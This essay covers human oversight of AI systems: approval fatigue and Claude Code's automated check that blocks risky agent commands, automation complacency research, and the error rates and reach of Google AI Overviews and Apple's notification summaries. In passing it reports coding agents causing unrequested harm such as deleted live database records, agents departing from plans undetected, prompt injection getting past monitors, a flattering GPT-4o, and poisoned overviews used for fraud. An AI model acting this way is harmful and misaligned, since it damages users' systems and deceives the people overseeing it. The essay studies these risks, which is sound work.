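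People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. A plan is probably easier to judge than a technical command that comes after dozens of others, but reviewing the plan offers limited protection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who trust that an agent will do what its plan says, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. If the agent departs from its plan and the tests don't detect the problem, these developers probably won't notice it either.

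Automated checks can make up for a reduction in human checking. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace approval requests in Claude Code with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. If the same figures held in ordinary use, the share of dangerous commands that go uncaught would fall from about 86% to 11%, and agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through.

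Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of approving requests and that auto mode is the better system. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wants more independent confirmation that the check can stop attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads.

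### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about factories and aircraft in which a machine does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may be a novice again. Yet the person takes over when conditions are unusual and the job demands more skill than normal. The person also knows little about the current state of the process, whereas operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it.

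Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training. She warns that the first people to supervise a machine rely on skills they learned by doing the work themselves, and that their successors will lack those skills.

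*The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses the loss of skill as a formula. Suppose a person does a share h of the work actively and leaves the rest to an AI system. They learn at rate φ from the system's failures, which occur in a share π of cases, and lose skill at rate γ on the work they leave to the system. Their skill holds steady or grows if φπh is at least γ(1 − h), so the smallest share they must do actively is

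$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

As failures become rarer, π falls and this share rises. The paper estimates it at 92% for radiologists, who would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI. By the same formula, halving the failure rate again would raise the share to about 96%. The 92% estimate assumes that people learn only from the system's failures. If they also learn half as much from checking its correct answers, the share drops to 67%.

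Experiments on older kinds of automation give Bainbridge some support. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main statistical evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given step or took over later steps in the sequence of collecting information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers ranked the versions of the system in each experiment by degree of automation and by people's performance. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a statistic that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

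More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (average tau of 0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). People with more automation also understood less of what was going on (−0.29). This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall farther.

The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared systems that only analyze information with systems that also choose what to do. Tau was 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. A chatbot that explains an error differs in a similar way from an agent that decides how to fix it. However, these experiments varied how much the automation did, not how accurate it was, so they are more relevant to access than to trust. Most participants were students, and the method does not account for the size of the effects.

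In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions on expert operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect. Trained professionals may cope better than students, but this remains unsettled.

Rare failures also weaken the financial incentive to check. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a worker reviews the output of an AI system with failure rate f and can put in more or less effort, e. Suppose the employer pays a bonus B for each correct output. A little extra effort raises the chance of catching a failure by d′(e) and costs the worker k′(e). The worker will make that effort only if the bonus is at least

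$$B = \frac{k'(e)}{f\,d'(e)}$$

If the AI's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, the employer has to offer ten times the bonus to get people to check its output with the same care. More generally, the paper proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the output, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves.

### When accuracy and uncaught failures both rise

A hypothetical office uses AI to draft 10,000 contracts a month. The old system makes a serious error in 5% of them, or 500 contracts. The staff are used to finding errors and catch 90% of them, so 50 bad contracts reach clients. A new system makes serious errors in only 2%, or 200 contracts. The staff now see errors less often, and they catch only 60% of them. As a result, 80 bad contracts reach clients, even though the AI makes 60% fewer errors. To keep the number at 50, the staff would have had to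 catch 75% of the errors.

If the office also used the time it saved to draft twice as many contracts, 160 bad ones would reach clients. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a similar case in which AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

Complacency can increase uncaught errors most where people now check carefully, because the uncaught share can't exceed 100%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment already missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so if they had stopped looking altogether, only about 16% more would have got through. The office in the example missed only 10% of errors at first, so the number it missed could grow tenfold.

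Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to show when a better AI system could make joint work worse. In the model, a worker divides limited time between doing each project well and completing more projects. A better system always improves the overall result if the worker judges the AI correctly, but a worker who overrates it cuts their effort too far, and over some range a better system then produces a worse result. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds that quality can also suffer when the worker judges the AI correctly. A small improvement in the AI may lead a worker to stop checking altogether, which can be rational for the worker but bad for the employer.

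Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same overall reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Does accuracy make people rely on AI?

These arguments depend on people relying more on a system as it becomes more accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model and could change their answers. For the first four discussions, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half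 the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how much the students had come to rely on the model.

When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes, so people kept their initial trust in the accurate assistant.

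*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect. Its 577 American participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about average winnings would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. From one failure to five, the average bid fell by $0.06, less than a third of the $0.20 drop this calculation implies. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions for the tool.

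Both experiments show that the accuracy people observe affects how much they rely on AI. The researchers set that accuracy themselves and did not compare a stronger model with a weaker one, so the experiments do not show that capability affects reliance. People would rely more on a more capable model for this reason only if they could tell that it was right more often. Programmers often can, since faulty code tends to crash, but someone who asks about a medical symptom may never find out whether the answer was right.

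In other experiments, people relied heavily on AI advice even when it was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which AI advice was available but usually wrong. Mere access to the advice almost eliminated people's willingness to say they did not know an answer. Paying them for accuracy helped, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions on a set of low-confidence questions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones.

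A product's design can change how much people rely on an AI system even when the system stays the same. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers faster when they also saw either source passages or an explanation by a language model, but those who saw the explanations missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with favorable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer. People could therefore rely on a weak system as much as a strong one if the weak system sounds confident, is convenient to use and is hard to check.

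### Whether high stakes keep adoption slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that companies will quickly hand important decisions to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI methods can improve fast while adoption takes decades, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as forecasting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple techniques that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used, and regulators often enforce caution.

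Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a gap between capability and reliability. A system may succeed in most tests and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers had to make each stage safe before expanding to the next. Even a product that is available to everyone at once takes time to change how people work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

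Much of the evidence suggests that agents are still used in limited ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled, and no other field for more than a few percent. Companies also seem to grant agents less freedom than the models could handle. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams, it left the setting off for large organizations so that their administrators could review it first.

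Their own examples also show that caution can fail. One is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the developer's tests. Hospitals adopted it, but it missed two thirds of cases. The testers had not noticed that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

The stakes depend on a system's access as well as on its industry. Companies have adopted agents fastest in programming, which looks like low-stakes work, but a coding agent may have access to the live databases of a bank or a hospital. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleted records in a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate in ordinary use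 must be far lower, but serious failures already happen in the field with the fewest barriers to adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control, and supervising AI to become a growing part of their jobs. Bainbridge thought people do this kind of work badly, and it has the most room to get worse in careful professions. Slow adoption may not last either. Yu, Fleming and colleagues summarize a model by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman in which the best course is to adopt a risky technology slowly and speed up as time passes without an accident. Companies that follow this course will take a record with no known accidents as a reason to grant more access, but failures may be missing from that record because people have stopped noticing them.

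## AI answers in search engines

Google's AI Overviews are answers that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the ordinary links. They are the clearest case of an AI system getting its audience from its distribution channel. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) calls the feature by far the most widely and passively encountered use of generative AI, though not necessarily the most capable. Many people who see an overview may not realize that a machine wrote it.

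### From glue and rocks to 2.5 billion users

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. People soon shared absurd answers, and overviews that told users to eat glue and rocks caused a furor, according to Fortune. Google responded by showing overviews for fewer searches and limiting their use of satire and forum posts.

Google then expanded AI Overviews again. By May 2025, the feature had 1.5 billion monthly users in 200 countries, according to Engadget's *1.5 billion people see Google's AI Overviews each month*. It reached 2 billion that summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google's AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users*. In a May 2026 speech, *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the number at more than 2.5 billion.

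AI Overviews passed 1.5 billion monthly users in one year, while ChatGPT took almost four years to reach 1.2 billion weekly users. The two counts are not equivalent, since someone who sees a single overview in a month presumably counts as a user. AI Overviews spread quickly because Google Search already had billions of users, and the overviews appeared on a page they were already visiting. The adoption threshold hardly applies, because nobody has to learn to use an overview or decide that it is better than the alternative.

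Google also offers AI Mode, a chatbot version of search that takes follow-up questions. People have to open it, so its more than 1 billion monthly users chose it to some degree. But Google promotes it on the search page, and since early 2026 users have been able to start an AI Mode conversation directly from an overview. Pichai says that people who use the AI features search more. If that's right, the features' quality adds to the reach they get from being part of Google Search, but he gave no comparison that would show how much.

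### Why search favors fast, cheap models

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If 43% of them showed an AI overview and Google generated each one from scratch, a model that cost one cent more per answer would add more than $21 billion a year to Google's costs. Advertisers pay for search, so Google can't simply charge users more for harder questions.

Speed matters as well, because people expect search results almost at once. Pichai said 27 years of work on Search had taught the company that "latency matters". He said Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, produces text four times as fast as other frontier models, at less than half the price of comparable ones.

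Google's choice of models fits these constraints. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google said it planned to send the new model only the most challenging questions and keep using faster models for simpler tasks. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reports that Gemini 3 became the standard model for overviews worldwide in January 2026. But Gemini 3 is a family of models, and Search was probably running the less capable Flash version, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. For AI Mode, Google announced Gemini 3 Flash as the default, promising its reasoning at the speed users expect of Search. The switch to the next Flash model came on May 19, according to TechWyse's *Google Overhauls Search With Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026).

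By late 2026, Google offered its strongest models in Search only to subscribers. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google calls its strongest model, is available to them in AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode*), as is the newer Gemini 4 Neon (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*). Everyone else gets Gemini 4 Hydrogen in AI Mode. For AI Overviews, Google uses Hydrogen only on the hardest questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*).

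The models behind AI overviews are weak only compared with the best models available at the same time. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Google's previous Pro model, which was larger and slower, on almost all benchmarks. A cheap model used in search may be only months behind the best models, and it improves with every generation.

### How often the overviews are wrong

The best-known measurement comes from Oumi, an AI startup that tested Google's AI overviews at the request of the New York Times. The Times published the results in April 2026, and the article also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi typed 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, into Google. In October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, 85% of the overviews were correct, and in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3, 91% were correct.

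In a typical error, the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. It linked to three pages. One did not mention the opening date, one was vague about it, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years.

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the overviews' claims. The newspaper reported that 37% of correct answers had at least some unsupported content in October and 56% in February. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that those percentages are shares of all answers, right or wrong, and come from only 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both dates. The share of correct answers with unsupported content rose from about 42% to 60%. The 91% figure is also based on the 1,609 February overviews that Oumi could assess, not on all 4,326 searches.

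Oumi counted an answer as unsupported if any claim in it lacked support, so a model that writes longer answers would score worse even if each claim were just as reliable. Oumi also checked each claim only against the passage Google had linked to. Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages and found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims lacked support, compared with about a third in Oumi's test. Only 2.7% contradicted a cited source.

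Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. The second objection is stronger because, as The Decoder points out, OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had failed to answer, which makes SimpleQA harder than it sounds. The error rate on ordinary searches is probably lower than 9%, though no one outside Google has measured it. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked on its own, and the company says overviews do better because they draw on search results.

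AI systems also graded the answers, with GPT-5 judging whether they were correct and Oumi's own product judging whether the sources supported them. Staff checked samples by hand, including 25 accurate overviews. Oumi sells tools for building such checkers, so it has an interest in the finding that people need them.

The Decoder raises a more basic problem, that the test did not compare overviews with ordinary search results. Someone who clicks on the top link can also read something false, so the harm that overviews add is their harm minus the harm from ordinary results. No study cited here has measured that difference, but two have compared the quality of the sources. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. But people mostly click near the top, and the first link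 alone scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources for the same searches (0.78 against 0.74). On health questions, a second study found that overviews cited slightly worse pages than the top five results. The overviews' sources are therefore roughly as good as the links people would otherwise click.

### Recounting the wrong answers

The New York Times article reported that Google's AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, so if every search showed an overview and a tenth of the overviews were wrong, there would be about 57 million wrong answers an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion a year, which follows if half of all searches show an overview and 9% of those overviews are wrong.

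Measurements of how often AI overviews appear vary widely. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending American searches to Google in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7%. Half of those searches were about sports, and people searching for a team mostly want a score. Shopifreaks' *Google zero-click searches climb to 68% in early 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm SparkToro, using browsing records, found overviews on more than 20% of American searches in early 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that by July, two companies that track search results, Similarweb and Semrush, found them on 43% and 48% of searches.

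The table applies Oumi's 9% error rate to each figure and assumes that the American shares hold worldwide.

| Searches that show an overview | Share | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches, spring 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% | 7 million |
| SparkToro, early 2026 (Shopifreaks) | 20% | 10 million |
| Similarweb, July 2026 (Search Engine Roundtable) | 43% | 22 million |
| Semrush, July 2026 (Search Engine Roundtable) | 48% | 25 million |
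| Assumption behind "225 billion a year" | 50% | 26 million |
| Every search | 100% | 51 million |

If 9% is the right error rate, a fair estimate for 2026 is 10 to 25 million wrong answers an hour. If ordinary searches are easier than the test questions and the true rate is 3%, the range falls to 3 to 8 million. The assumption that half of all searches show an overview looks too high for early 2026 and about right for the summer.

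How often people see AI overviews depends on how they phrase their searches. In Xu and colleagues' sample, Google showed one for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. For searches that began with "how", the figure was 84%. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found overviews on 97% of about 500 English test queries. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions know less about the subject and depend more on the answer. If so, the people who see overviews most often are also less able to notice errors in them.

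### How many people rely on what they read

A wrong answer does no harm if the reader ignores it or checks it. The New York Times article describes a data analyst, Stephen Punwasi, who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but a headline directly below it mentioned the mystery surrounding that death, so Punwasi caught the error without clicking on anything.

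Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is the best evidence on what people do after seeing an AI summary. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, then repeated their 68,879 searches to see which ones produced a summary. About 18% did. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

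AI overviews appear mostly on questions and long searches, which might lead to fewer clicks even without an overview. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Pew's figures imply a drop of 47%, so the overviews may well cause most of it. People in the experiment were no more satisfied with their searches when they got overviews.

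These figures show that hardly anyone checks an overview against its sources, but not that people rely on it. Someone who doesn't click may have skipped the overview or been looking for something trivial. After about two thirds of all searches in Pew's data, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not among the results, and some of them were probably still looking for an answer.

If the extra 10 percentage points of people who end their session do so because they believed the answer, people would rely on roughly one answer in ten, and would believe about 2.2 million of the 22 million wrong answers an hour. The true share could be several times higher, because people can believe an overview and keep browsing. Search Engine Land (2026) reports that 68% of American Google searches ended without a click in early 2026, up from 60% in 2024, so reliance may have grown since Pew's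 study.

Most of these errors, such as a wrong date for a museum's opening, do almost no harm, but some lead to large financial losses. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly used false overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of them. False answers can be easy to plant. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, wrote a blog post naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and a day later Google's AI answer repeated the claim.

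### Errors in health answers

Ordinary errors are most likely to matter in answers about health. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an AI overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each question. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. In an earlier comparison, it had agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another.

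The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. They lost most of the missing points through omissions. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for those questions, 22.2% made at least one such claim. The overviews did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% of 413 directed people to care with appropriate urgency. About 21 did not, and a delay in an emergency can be fatal.

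The 22.2% covers only questions for which doctors expected a particular mistake, so it is not the error rate for health searches in general. HealthBench questions are also long, with a median of 31 words, though the main results held when the researchers kept only questions of 44 words or fewer. In Xu and colleagues' sample of trending health searches, only 27% produced an overview, and the cited pages supported 95% of the claims, compared with an estimated 57% in Agnoli and colleagues' sample. The two teams used different methods, but people who describe their symptoms at length probably get less reliable answers than people who type two words.

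Checking the sources would not have helped these readers much. Overviews whose claims were better supported by their sources were no more accurate. Overviews were also more likely to cite nothing on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice to keep the child awake did not appear on any of the pages it cited.

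Nobody has measured how many people act on such answers. People may be more careful with an answer about a drug dose than with an answer about a museum, and some will call a doctor regardless of what they read.

### What changes when the model improves

The switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 was close to an experiment on the harm formula, because the model improved while the product kept its place on the page. In Oumi's tests, the error rate fell from 15% to 9%. The number of wrong answers therefore fell unless the number of overviews rose to more than 1.67 times its earlier level (15/9). On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, the threshold was about 1.8, but that estimate depends on roughly 17 errors before the upgrade and 9 after it.

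The number of overviews probably didn't grow that fast at first. The search company BrightEdge found that coverage rose by 58% in the whole year to February 2026, according to Writtenly Hub's *AI Overviews Now Cover Nearly Half of Google Searches*. If the number of searches stayed the same, wrong answers would have fallen by 5% over that year, and by more over the four months between Oumi's tests. But growth varied widely by subject. Coverage of education searches rose from 18% to 83%, so wrong answers there would have nearly tripled even with the better model.

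Later growth in the share of searches with overviews may have undone the improvement, depending on which tracking company's figures are used. Semrush found overviews on 15.7% of searches in November 2025, according to SQ Magazine, and on about 48% the following July. At Gemini 3's error rate, that tripling would mean 1.8 times as many wrong answers as before the upgrade. The error rate would have had to fall from 15% to about 5% to keep the number of wrong answers level. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* (2026) describes a much smaller rise, from roughly a third of American searches to more than 40% in a year, which would leave fewer wrong answers than before the upgrade.

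The other factors in the formula probably changed less. Gemini 3's answers were harder to verify, but so few people check the sources that the share of errors going uncaught had little room to rise. The larger change since the launch is that errors have become harder to notice. Almost everyone could see that eating rocks was bad advice, and the mockery led Google to act within weeks. An answer with a wrong year or a missing drug warning looks like any other. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 28% of the overviews that passed a general check for factual errors still made a claim the physicians had warned against.

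The history of Google's AI Overviews suggests that weak systems can reach many people. The overviews had a mass audience when they were at their worst, and cheaper models still answer far more people in Search than Google's best models do. The history also shows that harm can fall as capability rises, since a better model in the same place gives fewer wrong answers as long as it answers the same searches.

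Google decides how many searches get an AI overview, and capability may affect that decision. According to Xu and colleagues, the company says it shows overviews where they add something to the ordinary results and where it has high confidence in their quality. A better model should meet that test more often. Other factors also affect coverage, which by Semrush's count fell by more than a third between July and November 2025, although the models had not become worse. Legal risk could also hold Google back, since a German court found it liable in June 2026 for false answers in overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Still, coverage grew quickly in the months after Gemini 3 arrived. If the better model was part of the reason, reach followed capability here as well, through Google's decision rather than any choice by the people searching.

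## AI features switched on by default in phones, computers and apps

Phones, office software and messaging apps, like search engines, bring AI to people who did not seek it out. Apple, Microsoft, Meta and others have added AI features to these products, often switched on by default. Some of these features gained huge audiences, while others attracted few regular users.

### Why defaults stick

Many people keep default settings because they never notice that they could change them, and others put off changing them because it takes some effort. Some also treat a default as a recommendation, assuming that the company chose it because it works well. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* makes a similar point, that the prominence of AI summaries at the top of search results implies that they are reliable.

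The best measurements come from web search. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record 2,354 participants' desktop searches. Before the experiment, 96% of the participants used Google for most searches.

The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded those who accepted to switch back afterwards, and Bing's share among them was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months.

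In a final survey, 42% of the people who had stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to, while 38% said they preferred it. So roughly a fifth of those who took the money were still using Bing two months later out of forgetfulness or laziness.

A third group could earn a payment by using Bing for two weeks, and then chose a search engine again. When the payment was $10, 58% of Google users switched, and a third of those kept Bing afterward. Most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. A default can therefore give a product users who don't want it, but it can also help people discover a product they like.

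Allcott and colleagues also tested how people respond when a product gets worse. For some of the people they paid to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of the search results. These people rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share among them fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. If people respond similarly to AI features, a company could switch a default feature to a less reliable model and lose few users.

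The participants were more educated than the average American, and people may find it harder to change defaults on a phone. A more important limit in applying the experiment to AI is that all the participants already searched the web, so the default affected only which search engine they used. People have no similar habit of using an AI assistant, so they need a reason to press a button that opens one.

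### False headlines on the iPhone

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs, includes notification summaries. When an app sends several notifications, a language model automatically condenses them into a short overview on the lock screen.

Apple Intelligence reached the UK on December 11, 2024. That week, some users saw a notification under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The notification summarized two other stories correctly. In November, Apple Intelligence had apparently summarized a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested".

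Simon Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from Apple's own small model, which runs on the phone. Apple (2024) gave the model's size as about 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. As in search, the distribution channel favored a weak model, because a phone has limited memory and power, and a model on the phone can read private messages without sending them to a server.

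Apple had trained the model specifically to write summaries and tested it on 750 examples each of emails, messages and notifications. Overall, human graders preferred its summaries to those of a comparable model. Apple acknowledged that summaries sometimes left out important nuance, which is roughly what happened when a summary reported an arrest warrant as an arrest.

A test of 750 summaries can easily miss rare errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 summaries has about a 7% chance of appearing in a test of that size. In a hypothetical case where 20 million people each receive ten summaries a day, the same error would occur about 20,000 times a day.

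### Was the feature on by default?

When the false headlines appeared, notification summaries were partly on by default. Users had to turn on Apple Intelligence themselves and join a waitlist, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18.3 turns on Apple Intelligence by default*. This is presumably why the BBC called the summaries optional. But turning on Apple Intelligence also turned on summaries for every app that could send notifications, as iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* explains. Someone who wanted help with writing could therefore get AI-written news headlines without asking for them.

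Apple changed the default in January 2025 with iOS 18.3. Its developer notes, quoted by iDownloadBlog, state that this version enables Apple Intelligence automatically for new users and for those who upgrade, which gave Apple's AI features a larger audience. The same update, as 9to5Mac pointed out, turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps, a feature that had embarrassed Apple.

The audience was still small by Apple's standards, because the features needed a recent device. At launch, Apple (2024) listed the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, the iPhone 16 models, and iPads and Macs with new enough chips. Counterpoint Research's *Apple Has Shipped Over 450 million Apple Intelligence-Capable iPhones* (2026) covers sales up to March 2026, so the number of capable iPhones in December 2024 must have been much lower. Apple had 2.35 billion active devices in January 2025, according to 9to5Mac,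 so probably only a minority could run the features.

### Withdrawal and return

The BBC complained in December, and Apple promised in January to make the role of AI clearer. Critics said this was not enough, and Apple then suspended the summaries for news. Apple took about a month to decide, but a software update could then remove the feature from every device that installed the update. Google had cut back its AI answers within weeks of the advice about glue and rocks, and OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days. A company that controls a channel can remove a feature about as fast as it can spread one, provided that someone notices the problem and the company agrees to act.

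News organizations had good reason to notice the errors, which appeared under their names, and few other people had the same reason or influence. BBC News mentions reports that summaries of emails and text messages were also sometimes inaccurate. Apple kept those summaries and put them in italics. An error in the summary of a private message may do more harm than a false headline, but usually only the recipient sees it. Apple corrected the most public failures, which may not have been the most harmful.

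Apple brought back news summaries in a July 2025 test version of iOS 26, with a way for users to report errors, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). iDownloadBlog expected them to be on by default. However, Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, who reported that the phone asks users whether they want them. Users who turn them on for news see a red warning that a summary may change the meaning of a headline. 9to5Mac also describes this prompt and adds that each news summary is labeled as AI-written. Apple seems to have switched news summaries from on by default to opt-in.

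Apple had also improved the feature by then, but TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* still said notification summaries weren't ready. The warning, the label and the choice could all reduce harm even if the model stayed the same, because fewer people would see the summaries and those who did would have more reason to doubt them.

### Copilot in Windows and Office

Few customers paid for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, even though Microsoft put it in the Windows taskbar and in Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs that people use at work all day. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that it had sold 15 million Copilot licenses to businesses, whose employees held more than 450 million licenses for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Office. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reports that by July, still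 fewer than 4.5% of commercial customers paid for Copilot, and far fewer used it every week.

The share who pay understates how many people use Copilot, because Microsoft also offers a chat version without the paid license. Employers usually decide whether to buy licenses, so low sales might reflect tight budgets more than workers' opinion of the product. Weekly use, which is a better test of whether people find Copilot helpful, was even lower.

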